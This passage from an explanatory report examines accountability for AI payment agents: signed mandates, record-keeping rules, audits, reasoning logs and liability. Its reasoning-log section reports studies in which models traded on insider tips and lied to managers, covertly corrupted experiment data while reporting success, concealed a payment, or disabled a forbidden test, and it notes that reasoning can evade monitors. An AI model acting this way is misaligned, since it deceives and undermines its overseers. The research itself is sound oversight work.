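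AP2 also doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the mandates. If Jane disputes the purchase a year later and the merchant has deleted its copy, she may depend on what the agent's provider kept. Acme should therefore store its own copies of the mandates and receipts.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

In March 2026, Mastercard published *Verifiable Intent*, a draft specification for a closely related format it developed with Google. The specification splits the evidence for an autonomous purchase into three layers, each of which contains the key needed to check the next.

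| Signed by | Contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| The card provider | Jane's identity and the card's last four digits | About a year |
| Jane's device | The conditions on the purchase | 24 hours to 30 days |
| The agent | The final payment, for the card network, and the final basket, for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

If Jane approves the final basket herself, the agent signs nothing and her approval lasts about 15 minutes.

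Each party sees only the part it needs. The network receives the amount but not the basket, and the merchant receives the basket. Both parts contain the same hash, which proves that they belong to one purchase. Within a layer, the signature covers a hash of each field instead of the field itself, so Jane's software can reveal one field and the recipient can check it by recomputing the hash. The software mixes a random number into each field before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could work out the card's last four digits by hashing all 10,000 possibilities.

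AP2's current version uses the same technique and also gives the merchant and the payment companies different mandates. Verifiable Intent mainly adds a signed link back to the card provider. This privacy can complicate disputes, because an investigator may need to collect pieces from several companies to see the whole purchase.

### The wrong printer

Suppose Jane asked for a printer that works with Acme's warehouse software, and the agent buys an incompatible $240 model from an approved merchant. The price, merchant and quantity satisfy her mandate, and every signature is valid.

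Under Verifiable Intent, software checks the amount and the merchant, while details such as brand, colour and size are only "informational context". Compatibility with Acme's software would presumably be informational context too. Under AP2, Jane could list the exact product codes she would accept, but she would then have to do most of the shopping herself. If she gives the agent more freedom, her mandate will cover more wrong purchases.

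The record may even hurt Acme. Among the risks to merchants, Mastercard's specification lists customer disputes over agents' purchases in which the merchant can't prove that the agent had permission. A mandate supplies that proof, and the merchant's case is stronger still if Jane saw the basket before signing. Better records could therefore leave the total loss unchanged but make it harder for account holders to shift it to merchants.

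A mandate is more useful when the agent exceeds its instructions. Aashis Luitel describes such a case in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A customer tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service each have an accurate record, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The retailer saw only a valid login token, which the customer might have approved weeks earlier. If the retailer had required a signed mandate for this purchase, the order would have failed.

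### Evidence without a refund

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) calls purchases like the printer "authorized, delivered, and wrong". In her example, an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. She argues that a signature can prove what the customer authorised, but not that the agent understood the customer's preferences or acted in the customer's interest. No current rule decides whether the customer, the agent's provider, the merchant or the payment company bears the loss.

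*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), an individual proposal for handling disputes between agents, likewise distinguishes valid cryptographic proof from fulfilment of the contract. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding escrow and compensation to signed records of an agent's work.

AP2's designers say they aim to supply evidence that helps payment networks set their own liability rules, and the specification leaves dispute resolution to others. This is a reasonable defence of a technical standard, since a network can't apply a liability rule without knowing what the customer authorised. Mastercard promised more. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) wrote that Verifiable Intent would provide "clear proof of authorization, accountability, and recourse" as part of the company's payment service for agents. But the Verifiable Intent specification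 excludes dispute resolution, so any recourse would have to come from the network's rules, the merchant's terms or the law.

Wagman would put more of the customer's wishes into the mandate, such as a rule that the agent must ask before buying anything nonrefundable. That rule would have prevented the holiday bookings, and it is simple enough for software to check. This approach wouldn't help if Jane forgot to mention a requirement.

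For consumers, the problem is still limited because some agents have little freedom. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, requires a person to approve every purchase, though Wagman expects that requirement to disappear.

### Record-keeping law

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Providers and organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. In finance, the high-risk uses include judging whether a person is creditworthy and pricing life or health insurance. The Act does not list an agent that only pays a company's invoices as high-risk.

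These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

American brokers must already keep detailed records of orders, with no exception for those placed by AI agents. SEC Rule 17a-3 requires a broker to record each customer order, including its terms, the account and the time of entry. Rule 17a-4 requires the broker to keep these order records for at least three years and its daily record of trades for six. Since 2023, a broker can store electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or in a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and the identity of whoever made it. The rules don't specifically require brokers to record the model's version or the data an agent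 saw.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, comes closer to what an agent's record needs. FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, and work through complicated steps that are hard to audit. For generative AI more broadly, the report describes keeping logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version a firm used and when, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). This guidance creates no new rules, but FINRA states that using generative AI can trigger existing rules on supervision and record-keeping (DLA Piper, 2025).

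Banks have less guidance. According to Han, the American regulators' revised 2026 guidance on the models banks use excludes generative and agentic AI.

A Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents with authority to act for a user to keep real-time records of what they do. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. The bill would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to find or develop standards for proving that a user gave an agent authority. As Luitel notes, the bill would not expressly require the companies involved to link their records, so it might not resolve the dispute over the shirt.

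For now, Acme mostly has to decide for itself what its invoice agent should record. Ordinary accounting records would show that the company paid $4,900, but probably not which model prepared the payment or what it had read.

### Audits of Indonesian village roads

The best evidence that audits reduce losses comes from a field experiment with people. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A typical village received about $8,800 and normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. After the villages had received the award but before construction began, Olken told a random selection of them that they would certainly be audited.

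Every village had to account for all the money it received, so the accounts alone could not reveal theft. Olken's engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material was used, asked suppliers about prices and interviewed villagers about wages. They compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent, and built test roads to measure how much material is normally lost during construction.

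In villages without the promised audit, 27.7% of the reported spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in the audited villages. Estimates of the reduction ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points, depending on the statistical method and the spending included. Olken settled on about 8 points, or roughly $700 on a typical project. The 2005 version of *Monitoring Corruption* concludes that the savings more than covered the cost of the audits.

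The reduction seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Villages audited both during and after construction did no better than those audited only afterwards, when it was too late to correct anything. The threat also worked better when officials had more to lose. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, audits cut missing spending to an estimated 6%.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money was missing. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as poorly kept ledgers or missing receipts, and few would have proved theft. The villages hid the missing money by overstating quantities of materials and labour, which are harder to check than prices. An auditor at Acme who only verifies hashes and signatures could miss false invoices in the same way. Checking whether the vendor delivered what it billed for would be more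 useful.

### Fraud surveys

In surveys of company fraud, monitoring is also associated with smaller losses. The 2024 *Report to the Nations* covers cases investigated by members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. In those cases, organisations that proactively analysed their data had a median loss about half that of organisations that didn't, and the difference was similar for surprise audits.

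These figures can't show that monitoring caused the difference. Companies that pay for it may also have better managers and stricter payment limits. The survey also counts only frauds that someone discovered. Suppose two companies each suffer frauds of $10,000, $50,000 and $500,000. The company with monitoring discovers all three, so its median loss is $50,000. The other misses the smallest and reports a median of $275,000, although both lost the same amount. The median also barely reflects the rare frauds that could ruin a company.

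### Whether audits deter an AI agent

The officials in Olken's study could lose their reputation or an election if auditors exposed them. An AI agent has no salary or career to protect, and it may not know that Acme keeps a log. Acme could warn the agent about audits in its prompt, but the warning might work no better than a spending limit written there. Many of the agent's mistakes are also unintended. An agent that misreads an invoice isn't weighing the benefit against the chance of getting caught, so a higher chance of an audit wouldn't deter the mistake.

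Acme can measure the effect of a warning more easily than Olken could. It can run the agent on several hundred old invoices, some of them false, once with the warning and once without. If the agent pays as many false invoices either way, the warning is useless.

Audits can still help by showing Acme what to correct. Olken found little sign of this benefit, but each village was building only one road, whereas an agent may repeat the same mistake in hundreds of payments. If the agent has begun sending its whole monthly allowance to a fraudster, an audit in the first week can let Acme stop it before it sends a second month's allowance. But an audit can't undo a single irreversible transfer large enough to ruin the company.

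The people around the agent have more to lose from an audit than the agent does. A vendor that pads its invoices may lose Acme's business, and an employee who tells the agent to pay a friend's company may lose their job. Jane may read requests more carefully if someone checks her approvals, and the agent's provider may fix faults sooner if the record could make it liable.

How often Acme must audit depends on the penalty for fraud. Suppose a vendor considers sending a false $400 invoice, and Acme audits a random 10% of payments closely enough to expose any fraud. The vendor has a 90% chance of keeping the $400, which is an average gain of $360. To cancel that out, the penalty for getting caught must be at least $3,600. At a 50% audit rate, a penalty of $400 would be enough. Neither rate would deter a thief abroad who expects no penalty.

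Deterrence can also push dishonest people towards whatever the auditors ignore. In the audited villages, project officials gave more jobs to their relatives, which the auditors didn't check. At Acme, an employee who knows that the agent's payments are logged might influence the list of approved vendors instead, so the audit should cover changes to that list too.

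## Logs of the agent's reasoning

Acme's transaction record can show that the agent paid $4,900 to a fraudster, but not why the agent treated the invoice as genuine. Many agents also produce text about their reasons, which Acme can keep as a reasoning log. How much an investigator can learn from this text depends partly on when the agent wrote it.

### Before the payment, after it, or in summary

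The term "reasoning log" covers three kinds of text:

- Reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, is what the model writes before it acts. The model takes its own earlier words into account as it continues, so this text can influence the decision.
- A reasoning summary is a shorter version that a provider may show users in place of the raw text. It can leave out the sentence that mattered.
- A later explanation is what the agent writes once it has acted, such as a note in the accounts or a reply to Jane.

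The explanations an agent gives after acting are the least reliable evidence of why it acted. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) demonstrated this with a guessing game in which two models had to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so the model could not have been holding a different choice in each run. But when the models were later asked for their choice, their answers were spread across the ten options. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability.

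The models also wrote reasons to fit whichever option had come up. If Jane asks the agent in June why it paid an invoice in January, it can likewise compose a plausible reason on the spot.

### Testing whether the text is faithful

Reasoning text is faithful if it states the considerations that produced the action. A true statement can still be unfaithful. For example, the agent may pay an invoice because it contains the word "urgent" but write, correctly, that the vendor is on the approved list.

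Researchers can't directly observe what a model considers, so they change the input or the reasoning text and see how this affects the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways the reasoning text can mislead, each of which needs its own test.

| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it | Plant a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the text mentions the cue |
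| The model needs to write something to reach the answer, but the words don't describe what it is computing | Cut or alter the text, and check whether the answers get worse as expected |
| The exact wording carries information that a human reader can't see | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and check whether the answers get worse |

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that researchers were already planting cues and altering reasoning text in 2023. The best-known experiment with planted cues is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned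 it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%, so anyone relying on the text would usually have missed the hint's influence.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions without planted hints, although models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others.

These experiments may understate how useful reasoning text is, because a model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out. If a model can't do a task without writing out the steps, the text has to contain some of the real work. Davies and Bearman cite a Google DeepMind study on this point, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. The evaluation organisation METR also found in 2025 that reasoning text was much more informative when the hints were complicated enough that models had to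 work through them in writing.

Newer models need to write out less of their reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, and that Astra can do many more tasks without any reasoning text. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon is also harder to monitor than its past models, although its reasoning text is still readable and informative. Anthropic still finds some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, but less in its more powerful models. According to Davies and Bearman, none of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, so outsiders can't easily compare their models.

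Checking an invoice against a vendor file is easy for a current model, so Acme's agent could probably do the check, or skip it, without writing anything about it. Acme therefore learns very little when the log for a routine payment contains no suspicious sentences.

### The simulated insider trade

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues tested whether an agent would give its manager a false reason for a trade. Live Science's *ChatGPT will lie, cheat and use insider trading when under pressure* describes the design. GPT-4 managed investments for a fictional firm, with a private space for its reasoning and a separate channel for reports. The researchers put it under pressure with an email from its manager about the firm's poor results, a series of failed searches for good trades, and a colleague's forecast of a downturn. GPT-4 then received a tip about an unannounced merger, along with a reminder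 that managers disapproved of insider trading.

GPT-4 traded on the tip about 75% of the time and then hid the reason from its manager. After lying, it stuck to the lie about 90% of the time. Strong instructions against illegal trading reduced the rate almost to zero, but no version of the scenario eliminated the behaviour.

Shkolnikov objects that the researchers supplied the role, the pressure and the opportunity, so the result does not show that GPT-4 had a deceptive aim of its own. Shkolnikov's partial replication, with the newer open-weight models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, did find that both leaned more towards concealment when the manager didn't know about the tip. The difference averaged 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, but depended heavily on the wording of the question. A false report can mislead an investigator whether or not the model had a deceptive aim of its own.

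In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation on seven open-weight models, both as single agents and in teams of three that divided the research, strategy and final decision.

| | Traded on the tip | Traded and kept up a false account when questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents | 35.4% of runs | 31.0% of runs |
| Teams | 68.2% of runs | 62.2% of runs |

In runs with an insider trade, agents kept to the false account under questioning 88% of the time when working alone and 91% of the time in teams. Working in a team therefore mainly made the trade more likely and had little effect on whether agents lied about it afterwards. The averages include runs in which the prompt encouraged ruthlessness, and all seven models are much less capable than the best current ones.

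In one example, a Llama model wrote in its private reasoning that it had used the tip and needed to hide this, then falsely told its manager that its algorithms had spotted the opportunity. An investigator who had kept only the report to the manager would have missed the accurate account in the reasoning text.

Frontier models from late 2026 mostly resist this kind of pressure. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), they passed at least 93% of tests on refusing unsafe requests and reporting misconduct. Their failures tended to come from deciding for themselves that breaking a rule was harmless. For instance, a Claude Opus model approved switching off a faulty software test even though its instructions forbade any change to the tests. An invoice agent might similarly skip a check it judged pointless and log it as done.

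Some recent models still conceal their actions. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the models had objected to. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro planned in its reasoning text to "intervene subtly", replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded. It disclosed the change only when the project leader asked direct questions. Gemini interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs. Another model did so once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce such failures, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use.

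### "Vendor verified"

Suppose a fraudster sends Acme a $4,900 invoice in the name of an approved cloud vendor but with a different bank account. Acme's payment software checks only the vendor's name. The agent pays and logs "vendor verified".

The investigator can compare this note with the agent's tool calls, the requests it sent to other software and the replies it received.

| Tool calls before the payment | What the investigator learns |
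|---|---|
| The agent never looked up the vendor | The note is false |
| A lookup returned the vendor's name but no bank details | The agent confirmed the name and nothing else |
| A lookup returned the vendor's real account | The agent had evidence of the fraud and paid anyway |
| A lookup returned the fraudster's account | Someone had already changed Acme's vendor file |

The comparison works only if the agent can't edit the record of its tool calls. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, a company founder asked GPT-5.5 to tidy up a list of assets. The model replaced the line showing a $35,000 payment to the founder with a generic entry.

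If the lookup returned the real account, the tool calls don't show why the agent paid. The agent may have missed the mismatch, noticed it and dismissed it, or believed a line on the invoice that read "new bank details, already verified". If the reasoning text mentions that line, the investigator can test whether it led to the payment. Acme could give the agent the same invoice 100 times with the line and 100 times without it. If the agent paid 80 times with the line and 5 times without, the line would be a likely cause.

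Even this result would describe what the agent tends to do, not what happened in January. Getting it also requires the January model, which the provider may have withdrawn. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, cites an experiment in which frontier models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. The survey treats an agent's stated reason as "a claim to test, not a record" and ranks it below system logs, reruns and confirmation from outsiders such as a broker.

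Investigations are harder when several agents share the work. The survey cites a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs in which the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2%.

Acme can fix the fault without determining the motive. In the first three cases, the payment software should compare the bank account with the vendor file before it releases the money. In the fourth case, the payment would pass that check, so Acme also needs to control who can change the vendor file.

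### The verifiability gap

Some researchers think that a firm needs more than this before it can justify an agent's authority. Han defines the "verifiability gap" as the verification that a decision requires minus the verification that the firm's evidence can provide, or zero if the evidence is sufficient. The argument has five steps:

1. The more authority an agent has, the more evidence the firm needs to justify each decision. An agent that denies loans needs better records than one that summarises applications.
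2. An auditor can verify a decision through a faithful explanation or by reconstructing the process that produced it. Some standards require both.
3. Agents' explanations may be unfaithful, and keeping more of them doesn't help. Han multiplies the share of important steps on record by the faithfulness of those records, so a complete log with no faithfulness scores zero.
4. Reconstruction can fail because providers change their models and because agents lose information when they hand work to each other.
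5. An agent's authority can therefore exceed what the firm can justify, even if every decision was right.

Han would close the gap by giving the agent less authority, keeping more faithful records, or preserving the exact model and data behind each decision.

Han found that decisions changed across model releases, which is good support for the fourth step. Han's experiments also show that agents can repeat their decisions consistently without judging each case on its contents. As a chain of small-model agents grew from five to forty, its score for repeating its own decisions rose from 0.750 to 0.875, but at forty agents it escalated all eight money-laundering cases, whatever they contained.

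The first two steps are easier to dispute. A human clerk who writes "vendor verified" may also be rationalising, and firms have never needed to prove a clerk's motives to discover a missing check. On this view, a log is adequate if it helps someone find the fault and prevent the next one. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly argues that accountability concerns who is responsible and what remedy exists, which doesn't require a firm to expose all the reasoning text.

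Action logs can reveal many violations without any record of the agent's reasoning. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a system that logged only tool calls flagged at least one violation in 63.6% of the benchmark runs that contained any. It flagged none in the other 36.4%, and some of those violations might have been visible in the reasoning text.

This reply works well for Acme's invoices, because Acme can check the bank account regardless of the agent's reasoning. It works less well when the agent's reason for an action determines whether it was allowed. Two agents could make the same trade after the same tool calls, one because of public data and the other because of an inside tip, and only the second would have broken the law. Lenders also have to give reasons for declining a loan.

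An agent's motive also affects how far it should be trusted in future. Lynch and colleagues point out that a model that fails to notice harm needs different safeguards from one that notices and goes ahead. If Acme can't tell which kind of agent it has, it should assume the worse one when it sets the agent's limits. Han similarly argues that firms should rely more on limiting what agents can do when they can't trust the agents' explanations.

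### Storing, reading and sharing the text

Reasoning text costs little to store but takes a long time to read. Suppose Acme's agent writes 10,000 words for each of 4,000 payments a year. The text would take up only about 240 megabytes, but a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 2,700 hours to read it, which is more than a year of full-time work. Acme would have to read a sample or use software to pick out the logs that don't match the tool calls. Preserving everything needed to rerun old decisions costs more than storing the text, and Han expects doing so to make firms slower and less flexible.

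Acme may not be able to get the raw text of the agent's reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that competitors could train their own models on it, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They therefore recommend access for qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, rather than for every customer. METR has already examined raw reasoning from several developers under agreed terms. A customer with only a summary can't check what it omits, so Acme should ask its provider, before any dispute arises, whether an investigator could see the original.

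The reasoning text also creates a privacy risk. While checking an expense claim, an agent may copy an employee's medical bill or home address into its reasoning, where people without access to the claim can read it. Acme could restrict access to reasoning text and delete it after a few months unless someone has opened an investigation, while keeping the payment record longer. However, if a fraud were discovered a year later, investigators would have only the tool calls.

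### Training on the logs

Davies and Bearman warn that if providers train a model by penalising any text in its reasoning logs that reveals bad behaviour, the model can learn to hide its intentions without changing what it does.

Suppose the provider penalises Acme's agent whenever its reasoning text includes a sentence such as "I'll skip the bank check to save time". The agent can avoid the penalty by doing the check or by leaving out the sentence. The logs would look clean in both cases, so Acme might raise the agent's review threshold.

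General honesty training seems more promising. Onyame and colleagues trained their models on examples of honest answers that had nothing to do with insider trading. The share of team runs with an insider trade fell from 68% to 37%, and the share with a lie maintained under questioning fell from 62% to 30%. The drop in trades shows that the training changed the models' actions as well as their reports. A provider that trains an invoice agent could check for the same effect by comparing how often the agent actually looks up the bank account before and after training.

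## Legal liability, escrow and collateral

Suppose Acme's logs show that its agent paid a fraudster $4,900 because it never checked the bank account. Acme can now fix the fault, but it also wants its money back.

### Who pays by default

The loss could fall on the account holder, the operator that runs the agent, the company that supplied the agent or its model, the merchant, or the bank. Acme is both the account holder and the operator, while a consumer who uses a retailer's shopping agent is only an account holder.

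| Party | When it usually pays | Why Acme may get nothing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its agent misleads or harms an outsider | Acme is the operator |
| Agent's provider or model developer | It broke a contract or was negligent | The contract may cap what it owes |
| Merchant | It did not deliver what the agent ordered | It delivered the wrong thing as ordered, or it was a fraudster |
| Bank | Nobody with authority made the payment | The agent used access that Acme gave it |

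The account holder bears whatever the others don't pay.

In the best-known ruling on an AI system's mistake, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the system's operator liable. In 2022, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after the trip. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

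The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning was conventional in holding that a company is responsible for what its website tells customers, whether the text comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. That protects outsiders from a company's agent, but it doesn't help Acme when its own agent wastes money. If the agent orders a $4,900 service that nobody needs, Acme probably has to pay for it. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

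### When an agent has the customer's password

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E limit consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers out of their bank accounts. A consumer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for slower reports. If the consumer doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement showing it, there is no limit on losses from later transfers.

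Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer started it without authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or password to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. A parent who lends a teenager a debit card to buy lunch is therefore liable if the teenager buys a games console. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, warns that the same exception could make consumers liable for their agents' mistakes.

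It is unclear how the exception applies to software, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. A consumer might argue that an agent is neither, so giving it a password is not giving the password to another person. But a transfer counts as unauthorised only if another *person* started it, so on a literal reading the consumer is unprotected even if the exception does not apply. If a court instead treated the agent's provider as the person, the exception would apply because the consumer gave that provider the password.

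The consumer has a better case when a criminal takes control of the agent, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. The official commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal obtained the password by fraud. A bank could reply that in this case the criminal never obtained the password and only influenced how the agent used it. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect court cases over agents to test the limits of consumer protection law.

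Banks are changing their customer agreements to cover AI tools without waiting for a ruling. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises terms, in effect since 24 November, that let the bank treat requests from a customer's outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Other major American banks are making similar changes, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on 8 December that California is examining whether such terms unfairly shift losses to customers.

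A contract can't waive a consumer's rights under the 1978 Act, but the new terms may not need to waive them if the law already treats an agent's transfers as authorised.

Acme has less protection than a consumer because Regulation E covers only consumer accounts. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) also applies to business accounts. State law generally lets a bank charge a business for an electronic transfer if the two agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. An agent that logs in with Acme's credentials passes that procedure.

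Cards are safer for consumers. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that the card networks voluntarily go beyond federal law by charging cardholders nothing for unauthorised transactions and giving them extra rights to dispute a purchase. The grounds for a dispute differ between credit and debit cards, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The networks fund these protections from merchant fees. An agent told to find the lowest price might therefore choose a cheaper payment system, such as one based on cryptocurrency, and give up the protections without the customer noticing.

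### The European Union's product liability directive

The EU's revised product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Under its recitals, pure economic loss, which means losing money without any injury or damage, doesn't trigger liability by itself. If a defective agent sends €900 of a consumer's savings to a fraudster, the consumer has no claim under the directive. The case would be harder if the agent deleted the only copy of the consumer's cryptocurrency key, because destroying that data would make the money unreachable.

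Even then, Acme would have no claim, because the directive covers only human beings and excludes data and property used for professional purposes. Acme would have to rely on its contract with the provider or on national negligence law, which often doesn't compensate purely financial losses when the parties have no contract. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

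### Giving the loss to whoever can prevent it

Wagman suggests putting each loss on the party that can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose the agent's provider could add a bank-account check for all 10,000 of its business customers for $50,000, while each customer would have to spend $500 to build its own. Together the customers would spend $5 million for the same protection, so the provider should bear the losses from a missing check. A New York enforcement attorney similarly argued, at the panel PYMNTS reported on, that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions.

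Card networks have used liability this way before. When they introduced chip cards, they made the merchant or the card's issuer, whichever had not adopted the chip, pay for certain kinds of counterfeit fraud. This gave both a strong reason to upgrade.

The Consumer Bankers Association also favors private network rules for agents, and it thinks new legislation is unlikely soon. Wagman doubts that companies will agree on such rules voluntarily, because each would prefer someone else to pay. The card networks didn't need voluntary agreement for the chip rules, because they could impose them on everyone who wanted to accept or issue their cards. No network has comparable power over the companies that build agents, although a network could refuse payments from agents whose providers rejected its rules.

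### The judgment-proof problem

Making the provider liable works only if the provider can pay. In a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell showed that a party that can lose no more than it owns has too little reason to prevent larger losses.

Suppose the provider of Acme's agent has $200,000 in assets. Each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that would cost its customers $2 million, and a $10,000 yearly test would prevent it. The test is worth buying because it prevents an average loss of $20,000 a year. But the provider would lose only its $200,000 if the fault occurred, so the test saves the provider an average of $2,000 a year. The provider would rationally skip the test, and its customers would bear the other $1.8 million if the fault occurred.

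The test would pay for itself if the provider had at least $1 million at stake. Collateral can raise the stake to that level, but only if it includes new money, perhaps from investors who would want to know whether anyone had run the test. If the provider pledges the same $200,000 it already has, its incentive to run the test hardly changes. Its customers would still benefit, because the owners couldn't withdraw that money before a claim arrived and other creditors couldn't take it first.

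A contract can create the same problem for a rich provider. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at roughly the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If Acme pays $6,000 a year for its agent, a provider worth $1 billion may owe only $6,000 when the agent loses $25,000. Here collateral can change the provider's incentive without new investors, as long as the contract lets Acme claim the collateral.

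Shavell's argument also implies that a party with few assets will take on too much risky business and have less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses that its victims would otherwise bear.

### A $10 currency exchange

Escrow and collateral protect different sums. Escrow works for payments that can wait until someone has checked the work. If Acme's $4,900 for a cloud service sat in escrow until its engineers confirmed the service was running, a vendor that delivered nothing wouldn't be paid. Escrow can't protect money the agent has to use before anyone can judge the result, such as dollars it must exchange or invest. A second party has to promise to replace that money.

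The Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua and colleagues proposed in April 2026, combines the two. The researchers come from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, universities and two companies with an interest in agents' payments: T54 Labs, a start-up that publishes the standard's software, and Virtuals, which runs a marketplace for agents. T54's founder told Fortune that the financial system can currently do nothing except pass all liability back to a human, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*

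Hua and colleagues explain the standard through a user called Andy, who wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars.

1. Andy's assistant agent sends the job to an agent run by a service provider and offers a fee of $0.50. The provider's agent asks for $2. Both sides sign an agreement that states the task, the fee, the deadline and how someone will judge the result. Every later step must refer to the hash of this agreement.
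2. The assistant puts the $2 fee in escrow.
3. The provider's agent asks an underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter quotes a premium of $0.20 and requires $1 of collateral.
4. Andy pays the premium, and the provider's agent locks up the $1.
5. The software collects the required approvals and releases the $10.
6. The provider's agent exchanges the money through a bank and submits the bank's receipt as evidence.
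7. An evaluator compares the evidence with the agreement. If the exchange succeeded, the provider receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If it failed, Andy gets the fee back and can file a claim. The underwriter pays a covered loss up to the policy's limit, and the provider may forfeit the collateral.

Andy pays $2.20 to exchange $10, so the prices are only illustrative. If the whole $10 disappears and the policy covers it, the provider loses $1 and the underwriter pays the other $9. At $0.20 a job, 45 premiums cover one such loss, so the underwriter breaks even if about 2% of jobs fail this way.

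### Who signs, and what happens without cover

When Andy requests a job directly, either Andy or the underwriter can approve the release of the $10. When an assistant agent makes the request, the assistant must sign, and so must either Andy or the underwriter.

Letting an underwriter replace the account holder here is less risky than it sounds, because the underwriter would lose $9 if the job failed. But the underwriter only has reason to check whether the exchange will go through, and it may not know or care whether Andy needs Canadian dollars. For the same reason, an underwriter could approve five useless software renewals for Acme.

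The job has no cover if the underwriter rejects it, Andy declines to pay the premium, or the provider refuses to post collateral. It can then continue only if Andy signs a statement accepting the full risk. Otherwise the software cancels the job and returns any collateral, and whether Andy gets the premium back depends on the agreement. Anyone who signs is back under the default rules, with a clear record of having accepted the loss.

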